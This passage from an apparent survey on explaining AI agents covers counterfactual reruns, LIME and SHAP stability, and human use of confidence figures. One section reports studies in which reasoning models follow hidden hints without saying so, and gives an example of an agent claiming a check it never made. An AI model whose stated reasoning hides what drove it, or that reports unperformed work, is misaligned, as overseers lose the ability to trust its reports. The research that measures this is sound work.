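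Suppose the agent chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in both the woods and the jungle. It is then cautious with probability 0.7 in the woods and 0.6 in the jungle. If we model the choice between cautious and bold with Gumbel-max, an agent that was cautious in the woods would also be cautious in the jungle with probability 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86.

| Option in the jungle | Ordinary probability | Token-level counterfactual | Counterfactual over meanings |
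|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cautious) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 2 (face the lion) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 (cautious) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 |

The token-level answer is certain because the same noise and the same probabilities always produce the same token.

This calculation adds a noise term for the choice between cautious and bold. The published equations keep only the noise that links an action to its meaning, not the noise in choosing the action. In this game, the option and the situation fully determine the meaning, so with those equations alone there would be no noise to carry over, and the counterfactual probabilities would equal the ordinary ones. The method therefore needs the extra term, which makes the answer depend on an assumed SCM again.

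Pona and colleagues tested the method on small language models. In one experiment, they changed GPT-2-XL's parameters so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, then asked how 250 recorded biographies would have continued. The most likely profession differed from the recorded one in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-level method. In another experiment, they replaced the last token of the prompt for a Reddit comment. The most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with the token-level method. When a language model defined the categories of meaning, the rates were 12% and 38% for the biographies and 27% and 54% for the comments.

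These results show that the method preserves the chosen meaning, as designed, but not that its answers are correct, because nobody can observe what the model would have written. The answers also depend on which meaning the explainer chooses to preserve. If the categories were "moves" and "stays put" instead of "cautious" and "bold", hiding from the bear would make different options more likely in the jungle. For the refund agent, a useful category might be whether it verifies a claim before paying, since the wording of that check varies from case to case.

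### Replays, real tools and cost

Many of these tests are difficult to run on deployed agents because companies that host language models usually can't guarantee the same output twice. Shah notes that results vary even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because servers process requests in batches of different sizes and small rounding differences can change a token. Some recent models don't let users set the temperature at all. Causal Agent Replay therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. A model run on the developer's own computer, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, replays exactly.

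An imperfect replay matters less for resampling, which draws new actions anyway and needs only the recorded text up to the chosen step. A token-level counterfactual requires an exact replay and access to the model's internal scores. Pona and colleagues' method needs only samples of the model's output, but may need many of them.

Running the refund agent 20 more times could pay the customer 20 more times, so Shah excludes tools with real effects and uses simulated ones. A simulated tool can return the results recorded in the log, but the log doesn't show how the payment system would have responded to a request the agent never made. Somebody has to supply that response, and if it is wrong, the rerun may point to the wrong step as the cause.

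The amount of computation depends mostly on how many steps the program has to test. DeFA made fewer than nine calls to a language model per run. CausalFlow's main experiments cost about $85, or between $0.05 per repair on MBPP and $0.51 on SealQA Hard, including the original runs. Resampling each step of a 50-step run 20 times takes 1,000 partial reruns. Computing Shapley values for the same run would take about 50,000 reruns, with 50 random orders and 20 reruns for each set of steps.

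A developer could use a judge to decide which steps to rerun. On Who&When, DeFA's answer was within three steps of the labeled step in about 70% of runs. Resampling the step it chose and the three on either side, 20 times each, would take 140 reruns. If resampling had no effect at any of these steps, the developer would have to search further, because the judge may have picked the wrong part of the run or the agent may make the same mistake every time.

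## How far an explanation can be trusted

An explanation is an estimate, and it can go wrong in three ways. It may change when someone reruns the method. It may stay the same each time but fail to describe what drove the agent. To check for this, someone has to change whatever the explanation cites and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Or the explanation may be right but people may misread it, which takes studies with people to detect.

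### Scores that change between runs

LIME and SHAP are popular methods that explain one output of a model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. For the refund agent, the parts could be the sentences of a customer's message, and the output could be the probability that the agent pays at once. LIME makes many copies of the message, deletes randomly chosen sentences from each, and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a formula in which each sentence adds a fixed amount. If z marks the sentences that a copy keeps and f(z) is the model's output for that copy, LIME looks for the weights φ that minimize

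Σ π(z) [ f(z) − φᵀz ]².

The sum runs over the copies. φᵀz adds up the weights of the kept sentences, and these weights are the explanation. π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, uses a different π so that the weights estimate Shapley values, which divide the output among the sentences as they earlier divided an effect among agents.

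Because the copies are random, a second run gives different weights. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues describe one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, for whom LIME's weights from 100 copies contradicted its weights from 2,000. They therefore built BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of both methods, which treat each output as φᵀz plus a random error and calculate the range of weights that the copies support. The ranges for this defendant overlapped too much at 100 copies to show which feature mattered most, but at 2,000 copies it was clearly the defendant's sex.

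Slack and colleagues tested the ranges by calculating 95% intervals from 100 copies and checking how often they contained the score from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, and BayesSHAP's 88% to 98%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies. For pictures of the digit 4, the method estimated that it needed 200 to 20,000 further copies, depending on the picture and the precision required. Explaining an agent that acts partly at random takes even more computation, because the agent must be run several times on each copy to estimate one probability.

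An interval shows how unstable an explanation is but doesn't make it more stable. With the same copies and the same π, BayesLIME's central estimate is identical to LIME's. Slack and colleagues report that their versions were 53% more stable on average when the input changed slightly, but that gain probably comes from another part of their method, which picks new copies where the current explanation's prediction of the model's output is most uncertain.

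A weight can also be misleading even when its interval is narrow. Suppose the refund agent pays at once only if the message both reports damage and mentions a photo. If LIME samples all four combinations equally and includes a constant in its formula, it gives each of the two sentences a weight of 0.5, and more copies only tighten the interval around 0.5. But deleting the photo sentence from this message would lower the probability of payment from 1 to 0. The error in BayesLIME's formula would be a warning, because the formula would miss the true output by 0.25 on every copy, however many copies it sampled. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this weakness whenever a model's behaviour is far from linear.

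They also asked 31 people to name the digits in images after hiding the parts that either BayesLIME or LIME scored highest. People were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's choices hidden and 25.7% with LIME's (p = 0.028). This suggests that BayesLIME found parts that matter more to people, but those may not be the parts that the classifier used.

### Choosing an explanation by the kind of uncertainty

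Instead of attaching an interval to one kind of explanation, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, let a classifier's uncertainty determine what to tell the user:

- if epistemic uncertainty is high, say only that the model lacks data on such cases;
- if epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual, which here means the most similar training example from another class;
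- if both are low, give SHAP scores.

They reason that high aleatoric uncertainty marks regions where cases of different classes lie close together. It is easy to find a similar case with a different result there, but SHAP scores tend to change between neighbouring cases. The scores should be steadier where the classes are well separated.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten tabular datasets, using three measures of uncertainty. The table shows their rank correlations, averaged over the datasets. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

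| How aleatoric uncertainty was measured | Correlation with distance to the counterfactual | Correlation with instability of SHAP | The same, without the 30% of cases with most epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the nearest training examples | −0.69 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Distance to the centre of each class | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Entropy across an ensemble of models | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

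The correlations have the predicted signs, but most are modest. The strongest one follows partly from the definitions, because the nearest-example measure is high when nearby training examples have conflicting labels, and the counterfactual is the nearest example with a different label. The ensemble measure, which splits entropy as described in the background section, has no such built-in link to distance, and its correlation with distance was positive for two of the ten datasets.

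The case for withholding explanations rests mainly on examples. Zhu and colleagues show that SHAP still produced a confident-looking list of causes for a glass sample unlike any in the training data, and that the counterfactual for an odd image made no sense. They did not test whether people make better decisions when a system withholds such explanations.

The withholding rule also needs a qualification for agents. When a claim is unfamiliar, there is little reason to think the agent was right to refund it, but something still led the agent to pay, and unusual cases are often the ones an auditor asks about. It would be better to tell the auditor what influenced the payment and add that the agent had no relevant experience. The rule also requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which a single fixed language model doesn't provide.

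### Stable rankings and failed runs

A consistent score may still leave a failure unexplained. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare feature scores with checks of an agent's full record. They first trained classifiers to identify advertisements for IT jobs, changed the advertisements slightly, and compared the resulting feature-importance rankings. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. These figures measure stability, so even 0.86 doesn't show that the top-ranked words drove the predictions.

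For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues used 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. They gave GPT-5 the record of each run without the outcome and had it flag six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of a booking. For the airline runs, they trained a formula to predict success from the six flags, then used SHAP to score how much each flag contributed to the prediction. Failure to follow the user's intent scored highest, followed closely by failures to track state and to use tools correctly.

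Such a ranking shows what is associated with failure across many runs, but not where a particular run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that explaining agents requires the record of the run. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because its six flags describe a whole run and contain no information about individual steps, so no scoring method could have located a failure from them. They did not score the inputs to an agent's individual decisions or compare GPT-5's findings with errors whose location was already known.

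GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed airline runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Of the flagged runs, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 73.5% of the rest. These percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere lists 22 and 28. With 19 and 31, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for the six kinds of problem compared. The web tasks showed no such pattern, but they had only two successes, probably too few to reveal one.

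Even a firmly established ratio of 2.7 would only be a correlation. In an invented example, half of all tasks are long, and GPT-5 flags 60% of long runs and 10% of short ones. Long runs succeed 30% of the time and short ones 85%, flagged or not. Overall, 38% of flagged runs succeed, compared with 68% of the others, which is close to what Chaduvula and colleagues found. Yet fixing the agent's state tracking would not raise the success rate in this example. The researchers write in their abstract that inconsistent tracking "reduces success probability by 49%", but they later concede that their method supports mainly correlational conclusions.

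A developer could test the causal claim by correcting the agent's notes about the booking at the flagged step and rerunning the agent from there, as Causal Agent Replay does.

### Whether stated reasoning matches what changed the answer

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and it is tempting to accept this text as the explanation. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. A common test has four steps:

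1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases gives the hint as a reason.

For the refund agent, the hint could be a sentence saying that the customer has been loyal for ten years. If the agent reliably checks the order when this sentence is absent but pays the refund immediately when it is included, the sentence changed the decision. Reasoning that cites only the broken lamp is then unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

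In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

A model's mention of a hint is weak evidence that its reasoning is faithful, because the model can dismiss the hint and follow it anyway. *Lie to Me* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Three language models judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on it to reach the answer. Reasoning that mentions the hint only to question it or verify it independently doesn't count. The judges see at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, so they can miss reliance on the hint elsewhere in a longer text.

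How faithful a model's reasoning appears can depend heavily on the standard used. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those cases but dismisses it in 5 of the 12. The reasoning is faithful in 12/30 = 40% of cases if a mention is enough, and in 7/30 = 23% if the reasoning has to rely on the hint. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so some switches may happen by chance. If 6 of the 30 would have happened without the hint, and the reasoning never mentions the hint in those 6, the rates among the 24 switches caused by the hint are 50% and 29%. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted in the same way.

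The rates also depend on how the researchers present the hint and whether they read the model's reasoning or its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports the first effect, which matters for agents because they receive cues from customers, tool results and their own instructions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the reasoning a model writes before answering differs in faithfulness from its answer. Someone who sees only an agent's message to the customer therefore can't assume that it gives the same reasons the agent wrote before it.

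Unfaithful reasoning can still strongly influence what an agent does, as inserted reasoning did in the maze experiments. The text can therefore be one cause of an action while leaving out others. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the tool call and result that followed, and pointing out any mismatches. If the refund agent writes "I have verified the order" and the record contains no lookup, this comparison shows that the claim is unsupported.

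### What people do with stated uncertainty

An explanation that passes all these tests can still lead people to worse decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) therefore judges explanations by the decisions that follow from them. It concludes that when people don't know how often an AI is right, an explanation has to give them that information directly, for example by stating the probability that the AI's prediction is correct.

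The refund payoffs show how much this could be worth. Suppose a manager reviews claims that the agent recommends paying, and 80% of them are valid. Checking them all has an expected value of 4.6 per claim. If the agent adds a calibrated confidence to each claim, 95% for half of them and 65% for the rest, the manager can pay the first half without checking, which is worth 7.5 per claim, and check the others, which is worth 2.8. The average rises to 5.15. But if the confidence figures, though correct, only make the manager trust the agent more and pay every claim, the average falls to 0.

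The scouting robot that Wang and colleagues tested is the strongest example of an agent whose stated confidence improved decisions. But the confidence figure also raised people's ratings of their own understanding, even though it explained nothing, so such ratings are a poor measure of understanding.

A better measure is whether people can predict what an agent will do. In the StarCraft II study, causal explanations improved such predictions without significantly raising trust. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people predicted an agent's action at each decision point before seeing the explanation for it. Their accuracy varied from one situation to another and did not steadily improve as they saw more explanations.

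Asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) asked people to rate a robot's explanations. They clearly preferred a stated probability of success to the expected returns, or Q-values, that the robot used to choose its actions, though a subgroup of experts rated the two about equally. The study left tests of comprehension to later work.

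Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) carefully tested ranges as explanations in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, though their study was not about agents. They had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI. One group got no explanation and another got feature scores. A third got a single counterfactual, such as the floor area at which the predicted price would pass a threshold, and a fourth got a range of such values. These ranges describe houses, not the margin of error of the AI or the explanation.

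| Explanation | Effect on the error in people's price estimates, compared with none | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Range of counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

The effects are regression coefficients, and negative values mean smaller errors. Only the ranges led to clearly smaller errors than no explanation. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues call the ranges superior.

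People who had seen ranges were no better at predicting the AI's estimates for new houses, but they were much more willing to let the AI decide. Seeing ranges multiplied the odds that a given person would choose the AI by about 54 (a coefficient of 3.99), an effect so large that many people probably chose it almost always or almost never. People generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so relying on it more was sensible on average. But the study doesn't show that ranges helped people recognise when the AI was wrong. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, ranges no longer significantly affected reliance.

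Merely giving an explanation can mislead people. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes psychological experiments in which people found a claim more likely simply because someone had explained it. People also preferred explanations with one cause to those with several, even when the longer explanation was more probable. This preference works against robust explanations, which often need more conditions. For example, "the agent didn't check" is easier to accept than "the agent didn't check, and the record would have shown the earlier payment", but the shorter explanation leaves open whether checking would have made a difference.

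The way a probability is presented also affects how people use it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of medical decisions in which people did better with percentages, such as 67%, than with frequencies, such as 2 out of 3, though they said they preferred words to numbers. Another study they cite found that people gave numbers less weight when an anecdote appeared alongside them. A vivid replay of one parcel that a phone call would have saved could therefore distract a manager from the accompanying statement that the call had between a 25% and a 90% chance of working.
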